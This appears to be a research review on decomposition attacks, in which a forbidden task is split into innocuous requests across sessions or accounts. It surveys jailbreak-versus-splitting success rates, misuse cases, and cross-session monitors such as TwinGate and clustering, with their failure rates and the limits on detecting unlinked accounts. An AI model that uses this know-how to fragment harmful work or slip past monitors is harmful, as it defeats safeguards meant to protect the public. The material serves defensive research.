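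But getting pieces past a filter doesn't guarantee that the attack works. *Magnet* (2026) compared giving agents harmful tasks in a single turn, over several turns and across independent sessions. Splitting raised the success rate for some models but made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The comparison covered only two scenarios, so it doesn't show that those two models resist splitting in general.

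### A bound on the composed risk

Liao and colleagues asked whether better models make the attack more dangerous. They proved that

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

The terms are:

- *R* is the probability that the combined answers amount to something forbidden when the deployed model supplies them.
- *R*\* is the same probability for an ideal model that has learned perfectly how the training data would answer each permitted question.
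- *k* is the number of pieces.
- Δ is the deployed model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts those answers than the ideal model does. It is zero for a perfect match.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
2. The model answers each piece independently, so the divergences add up to *k*Δ. Combining the answers can't increase this total, because processing two sets of data in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart.
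3. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a divergence of *D*, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(*D*/2). Here the event is that the combined result is forbidden.

With five pieces and an excess loss of 0.001, the right-hand side is √0.0025, or 0.05. If the ideal model's risk is 30%, the deployed model's risk must be between 25% and 35%. With an excess loss of 0.1, the two risks may differ by up to 50 percentage points, and with an excess loss of 0.4 or more, the bound doesn't rule out any difference.

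Small values of the loss are hard to reach because it covers a whole answer. A model that is worse by only 0.01 per token (a word or part of one) has an excess loss of 1 on an answer of 100 tokens. The theorem therefore describes what happens as models approach the ideal, and we may learn little from it about any particular model in use. Training a model to refuse also moves its answers away from those in the training data, which increases Δ and loosens the bound.

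The theorem also doesn't imply that larger models are always riskier. If the training data don't contain the pieces of a forbidden result, *R*\* is close to zero, and a better model gets closer to zero too. But if the pieces are scattered among harmless texts in the data, a model that reproduces each piece more accurately also makes the whole result easier to rebuild.

Liao and colleagues tested this mechanism with 100 harmless how-to guides. They added the separate facts behind each guide, but not the guide itself, to the training text of some small models. The wider models, which have more parameters, gave the missing guides a higher probability.

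### Model size and 600 harmful goals

They then tested existing models on 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields. The same model always turned each goal into five neutral questions and combined the answers, so only the model answering the questions varied. For each pair of answering models, four other models judged which combined result would help more with the goal, without knowing which model's answers each result used. A result won if at least three judges preferred it.

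Larger models tended to win within both the Qwen3 family (0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (1, 12 and 27 billion). Refusals also mattered. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% of the questions outright, the highest share of the eight models tested, and its results were comparatively weak. GPT-5.2 refused less than 2% outright and another 19% in part, but its partial refusals often contained useful information. About 90% of the 24,000 answers contained no refusal.

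These results are better evidence of how the models rank than of how much harm they could do. The judges often disagreed. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the largest Qwen model, all four picked the same winner for only 20.5% of the goals. Liao and colleagues also had four models score each result from 0 to 1 for how convincing and specific it was. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but even the smallest Qwen model averaged 0.85. A model that small is unlikely to have nearly as much expertise as GPT-5.2, so the scores probably reflect how the text reads more than whether it would work. The study also didn't measure how much more an attacker gains by splitting a request than by asking directly.

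### Measuring misuse uplift

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures what the strong model adds as "misuse uplift", which is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the weak model can already complete every task, the uplift is zero, however harmful the tasks are.

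Most existing test questions were unsuitable because weak models could answer them or strong models didn't refuse them. Brown and colleagues therefore generated 4,800 new candidates and kept those that met three conditions:

- Several strong models that were willing to answer all gave the same answer, which the team treated as correct.
- Models with strong safety training refused the question.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

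Only 50 biology questions survived, all of them multiple-choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from each strong model when the team asked directly, when they used the most successful of four jailbreaks, and when they split the task with an improved version of earlier methods:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
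| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting requests beat jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. On models that refused less, jailbreaks often worked as well as splitting or better. None of these models is current, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

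The uplift has to be measured from the weak model's score, which Brown and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. GPT-5 scored below random guessing when asked directly because refusals counted as wrong answers. If each question has four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so the uplift is about 26 percentage points, rather than the roughly 49 points between GPT-5's two scores.

The improvement on the refused questions comes from information that the model would otherwise have withheld. It doesn't seem to come simply from spending more computation on each question, because splitting made the results worse on questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly. GPT-5 still refused about half of the pieces.

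The experiment used only 50 questions, so each one counts for two percentage points, and a different selection could easily have given somewhat different results. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project in a laboratory. The experiment shows that splitting a request can extract knowledge a model is trained to withhold, but not how often that knowledge would be enough to cause harm.

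### A case from Anthropic's records

Companies that run language models have found people splitting work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Iran who used free accounts, registered under 16 organisations, to develop spying software and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country. The operator broke the projects into web-development requests, each harmless on its own.

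Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "performed less consistently" after the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. It gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown. The company eventually linked the accounts and banned them. Cases like this show that the attack happens, but not how common it is, because a company can report only the operations it discovers.

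### Differences from a database

A database operator knows exactly what to protect. The newcomer's illness is one value in one record, and an auditor such as Audit Expert can calculate whether the released sums determine it. A language-model service has to keep people from gaining an ability, which they can acquire in many ways and to different degrees. The same three answers might let an engineer build the robot but not help a beginner at all.

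There is therefore no exact test for compromise. Glukhov and colleagues' measure comes closest, but it requires a list of forbidden questions with known answers and an estimate of what the attacker believes. Those are available for a multiple-choice test but not for an open-ended project. Even afterwards, the model's provider may not find out whether an attack succeeded. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking user who obtained pieces of code through several accounts and then probably assembled them into malicious software. OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service.

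The service is also rarely the only source of the pieces. The insurer may be the only organisation with its employees' medical records, but much of what a language model can explain is also in books or on the web. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the Russian-speaking operator any ability beyond what public sources offered. Other models are another source, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different ones at different points in an operation. A refusal by one service may then only delay the attacker. Uplift is therefore a better measure of the harm a service contributes than the content of its answers.

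Another reason the defences carry over badly is that the attacker in a decomposition attack wants exactly the same help as an honest user. In a database, noise can hide one person's value while barely affecting a researcher's statistic about thousands of people. Making a language model's answer vaguer, or withholding it at random, harms the attacker and the honest user equally.

### Harm as a property of a set of sessions

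Computer scientists distinguish requirements on each run of a system from requirements on all its runs together, which they call hyperproperties. "Every reply takes less than a second" is an ordinary property, because anyone can check it one reply at a time. "Replies take less than a second on average" is a hyperproperty, because whether a two-second reply breaks the rule depends on how long the others took.

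The harm in a decomposition attack is also a hyperproperty. Suppose a service forbids building robots, and a user who wants to build one needs answers about batteries, motors and sensors, each from a separate session. Any one or two of these sessions are harmless, but all three together break the rule. A filter that checks one session at a time therefore can't enforce the rule without refusing harmless requests. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that split its work on guided weapons across sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose.

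If the operator logs all sessions as one record, the harm becomes a property of that single record. The rule is then that the log must never contain all three answers, and the operator can enforce it by refusing whichever question comes last. Keeping a separate log for each account fails here, as it did for the insurer. If the attacker gets the answer about motors from another company's model, neither company has the complete record.

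A single log for all users creates the opposite problem. If three strangers each ask for one of the answers, the log will contain all three, although none of the strangers can build a robot. Sun and colleagues note that merging unrelated histories makes harmless requests look like an attack and causes false refusals. To avoid both errors, the operator needs linkage, meaning evidence of which sessions belong to the same person or group.

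## Monitors that compare sessions and accounts

A stateful monitor evaluates a request together with earlier requests. Researchers have built several kinds, which differ mainly in whose earlier requests they use. The narrowest checks only the current conversation, and the widest searches the traffic of every account. Checking more traffic can reveal more attacks, but it can also cause more false alarms and requires the service to store more of what people write.

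### One conversation

A monitor that reads one conversation needs no extra storage, because the service already passes the earlier messages to the language model for each reply. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes the task as estimating the probability that a conversation is a jailbreak and flagging the conversation if that probability reaches a threshold. Some datasets count every attempt as a jailbreak and others count only successful ones, so detection rates from different datasets are hard to compare.

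The monitor also needs a way to combine evidence from separate messages. Averaging their risk isn't enough, because five questions with a risk of 0.1 each average 0.1 even if their answers can be combined to fulfil a forbidden request. The system in *THRD* (2026) examines the conversation as a sequence, checking for set-ups such as role play, a drift towards sensitive topics, and earlier messages that form steps towards a harmful goal. It also assesses each reply after the user has received it and uses the result when checking the next message, because one partly helpful reply rarely does much harm but can show where a conversation is heading.

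*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes another system, TurnGate, which checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks the first one that would make the harm possible. The drawback is that the user has to wait for the check.

Yueh-Han and colleagues designed a lightweight monitor that tracks the direction of a user's requests through a session. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset accompanying the monitor contains 4,641 tasks.

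Monitors of this kind can work well when an attack stays in one conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether an agent was doing ordinary software work or solving a hacking exercise, which their test rules forbade. The monitor caught nearly every attack that ran in a single context, with false alarms in 5% of sessions. When the team split attacks across separate accounts, the same monitor caught only about 20% of them at modest false-alarm rates.

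Sun and colleagues also ran a version of Yueh-Han's monitor on a stream of requests from many users, with no information about who sent each one. The monitor raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless requests, and under load the slowest 1% of its checks took nearly a second. These results show that an operator can't simply apply a conversation monitor to a whole service's traffic. They are weak evidence of how the monitor performs on a single conversation, because a window of recent requests in a mixed stream consists mostly of messages from unrelated users.

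### One user's most suspicious prompts

Someone can escape a conversation monitor by opening a new chat. In their 2025 work on misuse uplift, Brown and colleagues therefore kept a record for each account. They first tried a window of the user's latest prompts, up to about a hundred. It worked when roughly half of the prompts belonged to an attack, but otherwise ordinary prompts soon pushed the older evidence out. Their improved version works as follows:

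1. A small safety model scores each prompt for harmfulness.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. Whenever the user sends a new prompt, a classifier reads the stored ones, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses all further requests from that account.

This needs little storage and one extra model call per prompt. The team tested it on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The harmful users' histories included pieces of questions that well-guarded models refuse. The harmless users' prompts were pieces of questions that the same models answer, taken from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. The two groups therefore asked about similar subjects, which makes the test harder than picking attackers out of everyday chat.

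The team reported the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attackers caught against the share of harmless users flagged as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless user, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two attackers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless users score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The attacker scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every attacker scores higher than every harmless user.

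Llama-3-70B had an AUC of 0.71 when it judged prompts one at a time and 0.86 with the buffer. Llama Guard, a smaller safety model that the team had fine-tuned on similar attacks, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater skill at learning from material in its context. Both models are old, so a current one might gain more.

With an AUC of 0.86, a harmless user still scores higher than an attacker in about one pair out of seven. An operator also can't tell from the AUC how many attackers the system would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Attackers who adapt to the buffer can push that rate up considerably. Like the insurer's separate logs, the buffer fails if the attacker uses several accounts.

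### Searching past requests for the same purpose

Liao and colleagues' system finds requests that belong together by searching a bank of past questions from all sessions, regardless of account. It searches with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that similar texts get similar vectors. The vectors from ordinary encoders depend mainly on wording and topic. In the robot example, these encoders would place a question about batteries near other people's questions about batteries and far from the same person's question about motors.

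To correct this, Liao and colleagues trained a small encoder on groups of questions that serve the same hidden goal. Training moves questions with the same goal closer together and questions with different goals further apart. When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the closest ones from the bank. A guard model then reads them all together and decides whether they point to a harmful task.

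The researchers measured retrieval by Recall@10, the share of a task's other questions that appear among the ten closest matches. On reworded questions, their encoder scored 0.649. The next best, a general-purpose encoder more than 25 times its size, scored 0.588. Before its special training, the researchers' encoder had scored 0.530, so the training mattered more than size.

The guard model Qwen3-8B flagged 52% of the questions that belonged to harmful tasks when given one retrieved question, and 74% when given five. With five questions that really did come from the same task, it flagged 77%, so perfect retrieval would have added little. A larger guard model, Qwen3-14B, flagged only 59% with five retrieved questions, although a higher share of its flags were correct.

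Because real traffic contains far more unrelated material than that test did, Liao and colleagues hid the test questions among 50,000 real messages to chatbots. The closest match still came from the right task 95.7% of the time. They then added five similar questions with a different purpose for each test question, and the figure fell to 77.2%. With these and some further competing tasks in the bank, the encoders they compared found the right task for only 51% to 62% of questions from harmful tasks.

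Similar requests with a different purpose therefore cause more trouble than a large volume of requests. This weakness is serious because decomposition attacks consist of requests that honest users also make. The test was also easier than live use because the bank already contained the rest of each task, whereas in live use the first request of an attack arrives before there are any related ones to find.

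### TwinGate

Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate for a service that has no reliable names, network addresses or session records. It stores two vectors for every request, one from an ordinary encoder and one from an encoder trained to recognise harmful purposes. It handles a new request in three steps:

1. It searches for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision.
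2. Otherwise, it searches for the earlier request with the most similar purpose. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it blocks the new request, and if not, it lets it through.
3. It stores both vectors and the decision.

Thousands of people may ask for the same harmless thing, and without the first step, TwinGate could treat their requests as pieces of one attack because they are so similar.

The second encoder is trained to pull together the pieces of each harmful task and push harmless requests away from them. It is deliberately not trained to pull harmless requests towards one another. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that grouped harmless tasks too, it performed far worse. The training data also include each complete harmful request. Two pieces may have nothing obvious in common, but each has something in common with the complete request, so training can group them around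 it.

TwinGate was tested on tasks that were not in its training data. It caught about 77% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A task counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one of its pieces. On average, the first block came at piece 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one would make the system slower to block, but it lowered the share caught to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

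TwinGate is fast because its encoders are small. On four graphics processors it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for filters that use models with roughly 7 billion parameters. Storage is a tighter limit. One processor with 40 GB of memory holds about 6 million requests, which is an hour of traffic at full speed. Sun and colleagues therefore merge similar old entries when the database is full. Detection held up when the database had room for a quarter of all requests, but deteriorated badly at a tenth.

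The false-alarm figure is probably too favourable, because the researchers took the harmless requests from general collections of coding, writing and chat instructions and did not match them to the attacks. The figure is therefore weak evidence about matched benign requests, which are ordinary users' requests for the same help that an attack needs. Adaptive attackers got through more often, though still less than one time in five in the researchers' own tests. Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of these designs under a fixed limit on false blocks and got much poorer results.

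### Clusters across accounts

TwinGate blocks a request on the strength of a single match. The 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues collects weaker evidence from many accounts and leaves the final decision to a language model:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request, together with its conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An encoder embeds the conversation, which means turning it into a vector.
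3. The system assigns the conversation to the cluster of earlier ones with the most similar vectors, whichever accounts they came from. If no cluster is similar enough, it starts a new one.
4. If the request itself looks very suspicious, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicion, the system escalates. A language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to allow it.

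Suppose the service refuses any request that scores above 0.8 and escalates a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. If five accounts each send a request that scores 0.45, an ordinary monitor would let all five requests through. But if the requests fall into the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.25, and the language model examines them together. The model is instructed to treat suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

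The system stays fast because it compares a new conversation with one average vector per cluster instead of every stored conversation. For about 99% of requests, the delay is close to the ordinary monitor's. Only the few that reach the final step take noticeably longer.

To test the monitor, the team built an attack in which a weak model directed separate GPT-5.2 sessions, none of which had the full task. The weak model solved none of ten difficult hacking exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% with this help. The team then hid such attacks among harmless conversations from coding and web agents. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

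| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering also led to earlier detection. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the team's measure of harmful steps before detection fell by about 30%, from 37.2 to 25.4. A missed attack is counted at its full length, so part of this gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching each one sooner.

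Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over ordinary monitoring narrows as background traffic grows very large. In the table, to catch around 85% of attacks, the monitor had to refuse about 3% of harmless conversations when there were ten for every harmful one, and 4.3% when there were a hundred. A public service probably has a much higher proportion of harmless traffic than either test.

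Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full access to its scores and clusters. They found ways to weaken it, and according to the paper, a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Unexpectedly, the exercise also showed that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because people reuse variants of a jailbreak that works, even after switching accounts.

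### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose a service has a million users and 100 of them are attackers. The table applies three pairs of rates from the tests above as if they were rates per user:

| Attackers caught | False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
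|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.2% | 77 | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| 65.8% | 1.47% | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| 85% | 4.3% | 85 | 43,000 | 0.2% |

Even in the best case, 26 innocent users are flagged for every attacker. For half the flags to be correct, the first monitor would have to lower its false-alarm rate to about 1 in 13,000. Sun and colleagues note that research on intrusion detection had already established that detection quality depends on such base rates and on how closely attacks resemble normal traffic.

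The guard model in Liao and colleagues' test shows how misleading a result can be without the base rate. With five retrieved questions, 91% of Qwen3-8B's flags were correct. If half of the test questions came from harmful tasks, that corresponds to false alarms on about 7% of the harmless ones. Among the million users, that rate would produce about 70,000 false alarms.

TwinGate's 0.2% rate of wrongful blocks is per request. If its errors were independent, someone who made 500 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. A service may be able to accept that if each block withholds only one answer. The same error rate would be intolerable in a system like the per-user buffer, which shuts out the whole account.

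A second check can remove many of the false alarms, which is one reason to escalate cases instead of blocking them immediately. If a reviewer cleared 99% of the 2,000 innocent users and confirmed 90% of the 77 attackers, 20 innocent users and 69 attackers would remain, and 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. These rates assume that the reviewer can distinguish attackers from innocent users, but when an innocent user has made a matched benign request, the reviewer may have no more information than the first monitor had.

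Comparing groups of accounts has the same problem, because ordinary users also act alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. A monitor that used only the content of the queries caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks, but attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in those tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was reliable without excessive false alarms.

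Many students work on the same problems in the same week because of homework deadlines, and companies run similar scripts from several accounts. In Khilar's tests, harmless groups of three or ten accounts that asked the model a standard set of maths questions set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real campaigns did.

### Privacy

Every monitor that uses more than the current conversation has to store what people have written, and the most useful entries are often the most private. The per-user buffer keeps a person's 30 most alarming prompts and drops the hundreds of ordinary ones that might have explained them. The saved prompts might be a nurse's questions about overdoses, or questions about weapons or tracking devices from someone with a violent partner.

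A monitor that compares accounts also uses one person's messages to judge another person. In the clustering system, the language model reads excerpts from several users' sessions before it judges the latest request. Any employee who reviews the decision would have to read them too. TwinGate can work with vectors instead of text, which reduces what a reviewer could see, but the vectors must still preserve enough of a request's meaning to match it with others.

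Deleting records early protects innocent users' privacy, but the monitor then loses the earlier pieces of any attack that lasts longer than the retention period. Sun and colleagues say that storing request data indefinitely would violate privacy principles, and merging old entries reduces how much TwinGate has to keep.

Liao and colleagues point out that searching across sessions is technically realistic because AI companies already store past chats so that their assistants can remember users' preferences. They leave consent, retention, access control and auditing to whoever deploys such a system. A user who agrees to let an assistant remember their preferences hasn't thereby agreed to let the company use their chats to judge strangers.

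A refusal can also reveal something about other users' histories, as it can with a pooled query auditor. If TwinGate blocks a request that the service normally allows, the user can infer that someone else has probably made a request with a similar purpose. A simulatable monitor would avoid this leak, but it would have to ignore other users' requests.

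## Limits on detection when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that compares accounts looks for similar requests, but similarity is only indirect evidence that one person will end up with all the answers. Sun and colleagues worked out how well the best possible monitor could do when nothing it observes reliably shows who will combine which answers.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose again that a service forbids building robots. It receives questions about batteries, motors and sensors, each from a different account, and it can't link the accounts. In one case, the same person owns all three accounts and can build a robot by combining the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to a phone repairer, a cyclist and a gardener who have never met, and none of them can build one.

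The wording of the questions, the accounts, the order and the times are identical in both worlds. If the monitor makes random choices, we assume that its random numbers are identical too. When the battery question arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. The record of questions and decisions is therefore still the same when the motor question arrives, so the next decision is the same, and so is every later one.

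If there is an attacker, allowing all three questions lets them through, but if there isn't, refusing any question turns away an innocent person. Refusing all three would stop an attacker, but the operator still couldn't tell whether there was one.

Further analysis of the same requests can't distinguish the two worlds. The service can compute suspicion scores, summarise the history, draft answers, read the model's internal activity or even retrain the model on the traffic. All of these start from the same requests, so the results are the same in both worlds. A better language model might recognise more reliably that an answer about batteries would help someone build a robot, but it couldn't tell from the question where the answer will end up. That would take evidence from another source, such as proof of identity.

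The two worlds need not be equally likely. If an operator knew that nine out of ten such trios came from a single person, refusing them might be sensible. But the operator can't get that figure from the requests alone. Refusing requests doesn't reveal it either, because the operator never learns whether a refusal stopped an attacker or a gardener. In practice, accounts, timing and wording often give statistical hints about who belongs together. Sun and colleagues let the monitor use all of these hints and withhold only who actually combines the answers.

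An operator who won't guess which accounts belong to the same person has to prepare for every possible combination. Suppose two accounts ask about batteries, three about motors and five about sensors. Any of the 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 trios could belong to one person. The operator can block all 30 by refusing both battery questions, but not by refusing only one question. In general, the operator has to refuse at least one request in every set that could complete a forbidden task.

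### The price of stopping one attempt

Few operators would accept any number of false blocks to be certain of stopping an attack, so Sun and colleagues calculated how much protection a limited number can provide. In their model, the attacker fixes all the requests in advance and sends one for each piece. The ideal monitor has the complete history and unlimited computing power, and can identify exactly which piece each request provides.

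The attacker's request for each piece arrives among ordinary users' requests for it. The calculation assumes that, given what the monitor can observe, each request for a given piece is equally likely to be the attacker's.

Suppose 4 ordinary users ask about batteries, 9 about motors and 20 about sensors. The limit follows in four steps:

1. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the monitor refuses the attacker's battery question. Nothing distinguishes this question from the four ordinary ones, so each of those has the same probability of refusal. On average, the monitor therefore refuses 4*p*<sub>1</sub> ordinary battery questions.
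2. In the same way, it refuses 9*p*<sub>2</sub> ordinary questions about motors and 20*p*<sub>3</sub> about sensors. The expected number of false blocks is *B* = 4*p*<sub>1</sub> + 9*p*<sub>2</sub> + 20*p*<sub>3</sub>.
3. The attack fails if the monitor refuses at least one of the attacker's three questions. The probability of this is at most *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>.
4. Since 4 is the smallest of the three numbers, *B* is at least 4 × (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub>). The attack therefore fails with a probability of at most *B*/4.

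In general,

attack success ≥ max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *D* is the number of ordinary users who want the task's least popular piece. In the example *D* is 4, so certain protection costs four false blocks, and a budget of one leaves the attacker with a 75% chance of success.

A monitor can reach this limit with a simple rule. It draws a random number once and, with probability 1/4, refuses everybody who asks about batteries. The rule costs one false block on average. Spending the same budget on a more popular piece gives less protection:

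| Piece that the monitor sometimes refuses to everyone | Probability of refusing | Expected false blocks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 1/4 | 1 | 75% |
| Motors | 1/9 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Sensors | 1/20 | 1 | 95% |

When several forbidden tasks have no pieces in common, the false blocks needed to stop each one add up. If the least popular piece of a second task has six ordinary users, *D* rises to 10, and one false block leaves each task with a 90% chance of success.

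The monitor should then use the same random draw for both tasks. Suppose it can protect each task only half the time. With a shared draw, it stops both tasks or neither, so an attacker who needs only one of them succeeds half the time, compared with 75% of the time under separate draws.

If no ordinary user wants one of the pieces, *D* is zero for that task, and the monitor can refuse that piece without harming anyone. The limit is therefore a problem only for tasks in which ordinary users also request every piece.

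As the service gains ordinary users, stopping each attack requires more false blocks. If the service had ten times as many ordinary users and still one attacker, stopping the attack with certainty would require 40 false blocks instead of 4. The false blocks would still make up 12% of ordinary requests for the three pieces.

### When ordinary users are recognisable

The monitor can block the attacker while refusing fewer ordinary questions if it can recognise some of the ordinary users. Suppose all four ordinary battery questions come from the account of an electronics club, and the attacker's comes from an account the service has never seen before. The monitor can refuse the first battery question from any unfamiliar account and allow later ones. The club then loses one answer instead of four, and the attacker does not get the piece they needed. If the club asks 400 questions, it still loses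 only one answer.

In the opposite case, the four battery questions come from four people who have each just opened an account. The rule refuses all four questions, so recognising accounts does not reduce the number of refusals.

Sun and colleagues calculated the number of false blocks in a favourable and an unfavourable case for a test collection with 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. The two cases use the same requests and differ only in how these are assigned to accounts. In the favourable case, full protection against a single attempt requires one false block per task, or 0.80% of the matched benign requests. In the unfavourable case, the monitor has to refuse everyone who requests the least popular piece of each task, which blocks 1,998 benign requests, or 17.54%.

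The higher figure applies when no two tasks share a piece. When the team merged pieces from different tasks in pairs, so that one refusal could disrupt two tasks, the figure fell only to 13.41%, even with 80% of the pieces shared.

Real services probably lie between the two extremes. The team drew 800 random assignments of ordinary requests to accounts and allowed the monitor to refuse 1% of matched benign requests. The attack succeeded 80% of the time in the median assignment, and between 36% and 91% of the time in the middle 90% of assignments. These figures are for the rule that refuses unfamiliar accounts. A rule that uses the history more cleverly can do somewhat better when ordinary accounts return often.

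That rule also puts the whole burden on new customers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts how research on online reputation ran into the same difficulty. Friedman and Resnick found that where people can easily replace their names, others have to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can't stop one person from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

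The favourable case disappears when an attacker can try blocked requests again, as Sun and colleagues both proved and observed in their tests.

### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

To find out how close existing monitors come to the ideal one, the team needed forbidden tasks with pieces that honest people might also request. They generated small programming tasks in computer security and ran them only in a closed test environment. A task qualified if it met three conditions:

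- Commercial models refused it as a whole.
- The attacker's own, weaker model couldn't complete it alone.
- The protected service answered each piece when asked separately, and the answers worked together.

Of the 491 tasks screened, 262 qualified. The other 229 failed because some of the code didn't work, so splitting a task often fails even without any defence.

For each piece, language models then wrote requests for the same help in harmless settings. A request counted as matched only if the answer passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's piece. In 91 tasks, with 365 pieces in total, every piece had at least ten matched requests. The team also used 1.5 million unrelated messages, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.

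The tests varied which of the requests for each piece was the attacker's, while keeping the text, order and accounts the same, so a monitor could not succeed just by recognising the style of the attack requests.

The rotation was a necessary precaution, because without it a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences could have looked like an excellent monitor. All the matched benign requests happened to begin with the same 162-character passage, which the original attack requests lacked. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. After the team removed the passage and the background text that followed it, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance.

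The team considered a monitor usable if it refused at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated messages. They set each monitor's threshold on separate tasks, then applied it unchanged to 21 tasks similar to those used in development and to 23 tasks from families that the defences had never encountered. The table gives the results for a single attempt, in per cent:

| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched benign requests refused | Attack success, new tasks | Matched benign requests refused |
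|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6 | 1.32 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.32 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering across accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 64.73 |
| Comparison with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.38 | 48.6 | 19.04 |
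| Log of what each request provides | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to a list of known pieces | 93.9 | 1.42 | 83.5 | 4.56 |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides | 0 | 22.34 | 0 | 25.49 |

All ten policies stayed within the limit for unrelated messages. On the similar tasks, the running summary was the best policy that also met the 1% limit, but it stopped only about one attack in 40. On the new tasks, it stopped nearly every attack but also refused almost two-thirds of the matched benign requests.

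Poorly placed thresholds explain only part of this. When the team chose thresholds directly on the new tasks, the best monitor that refused at most 1% of matched benign requests still let 96% of attacks succeed. With a limit of 10%, 60% of attacks still succeeded.

Several policies refused nothing because the team found no useful setting that met both limits. For TwinGate, the settings that met the 1% limit refused between 43% and 63% of unrelated messages. The adapted version had read less than 5% of a typical request, but correcting this didn't produce a usable setting either.

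The policy with perfect knowledge is the most informative because it never misclassifies a request. It keeps one log for all users, and once the log contains all but one piece of a task, it refuses anyone who asks for the last piece. This stops every attack, but it also refuses between a fifth and a quarter of the honest users who want the same help. The policy has to decide on each request as it arrives. With hindsight, it could have stopped the attacks on the similar tasks by refusing about 17% of the matched benign requests instead of about 22%.

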